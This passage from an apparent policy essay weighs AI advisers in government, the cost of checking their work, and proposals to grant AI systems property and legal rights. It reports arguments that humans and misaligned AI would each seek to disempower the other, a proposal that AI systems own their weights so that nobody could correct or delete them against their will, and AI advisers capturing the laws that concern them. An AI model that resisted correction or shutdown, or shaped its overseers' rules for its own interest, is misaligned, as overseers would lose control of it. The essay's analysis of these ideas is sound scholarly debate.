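AI could also make checking easier, which would weaken the third premise. Danaher argued in a later chapter, *Freedom in an Age of Algocracy*, that government by algorithm can liberate people as well as enslave them. In the earlier rubber-stamping example, the share of cases that the principal decided on her own knowledge fell from 60 to 20 per cent when her adviser became fully informed. An AI tool that halved the effort of her own investigations would raise the share to 40 per cent, and one that cut the effort by two-thirds would bring it back to 60. Advisers and checking tools may improve at different rates, and a checking tool built on the adviser's own model would probably miss many of the same mistakes.

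The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI systems will take over most decisions soon. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, because organisations must change how they work before they can make full use of it. They also expect people to remain in control, with more and more jobs consisting of supervising AI systems. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes the related objection that gradual-disempowerment scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, take uninterrupted technical progress for granted.

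Governments' experience so far fits the slow view better than the second premise. Most British managers who use AI say they keep it to basic administration, and Albania's AI minister still had no clear role in procurement almost a year after its appointment. The Emirati plan for AI agents will be a harder test of that view. Slow adoption would give governments time to set up logs and find rival suppliers, but it wouldn't refute the third premise. The supervisors that Narayanan and Kapoor expect would still need more effort to check a decision than to approve it.

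### AI systems with private rights

Some legal scholars propose giving AI systems rights while humans keep sovereignty. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) consider human-level AI systems whose goals differ from people's, and use game theory to argue that each side would by default try to disempower or destroy the other, although both would lose heavily. Suppose each side gets 3 if neither attacks and 1 if both do, while a side that attacks alone gets 4 and its victim gets 0. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1.

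Salib and Goldstein would change these payoffs by letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm. If peaceful trade added 2 to each side's payoff, each would get 5 from peace and 4 from a surprise attack. Peace would then last as long as each side expected the other to keep it. They argue that just protecting AI systems from needless harm, as the law protects some animals, would have little effect. In a summary for LawAI, a research institute, they point out that corporations and nation-states already hold the rights they propose for AI systems.

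Like corporations, AI systems could also gain power over the law without being able to vote. Citigroup has no vote in Congress, yet most lines of the 2013 swaps bill reflected its recommendations. An AI system that owned property would have interests in tax, competition and property law, and ministries might use the same system, or a copy of it, to draft those laws, which would be regulatory capture by the adviser itself. The legislature could still repeal AI rights at any time, but it might depend on AI systems to tell it what repeal would do.

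Private rights for AI systems would also have some advantages for the public. People could sue a system that had misled them, as sub-postmasters sued the Post Office, and a system with property could pay damages. AI systems with separate property might also have reason to expose one another's false claims, if their interests really differed.

Stronger rights for AI systems would remove some of the differences that make AI advisers easier to control than human officials. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that an AI system should own the computing power it needs to exist and its weights, the numbers set by training that determine its behaviour, and that nobody could take this property away. A minister could presumably still stop asking for the system's advice, but her government could no longer correct or delete it against its will. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) compares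 the problem with a carmaker's recall of a defective model, which becomes harder if the product is a person with fundamental rights. It proposes that courts balance those rights against safety, as they balance free speech against laws on hate speech.

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) likewise proposes balancing rights and giving AI systems due process, so that people could still shut them down. A court hearing such a case would need experts who understood the system and did not depend on it. Others reject legal personhood for AI, and the Future of Life Institute's Pro-Human AI Declaration calls for a ban on it.

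Governments can also regulate AI systems as holders of power without making them legal persons. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) treats some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside the people, the state and businesses, and proposes that each of the four check the others. The state could hardly check AI systems that prepared its decisions about them.

A legislature that granted AI systems private rights could forbid any system with a financial interest in a law from helping to draft it. To enforce the ban, officials would have to decide whether a copy of a property-owning system counts as the same system. *Against Coercion* leaves open how to tell AI systems apart when anyone can copy them.
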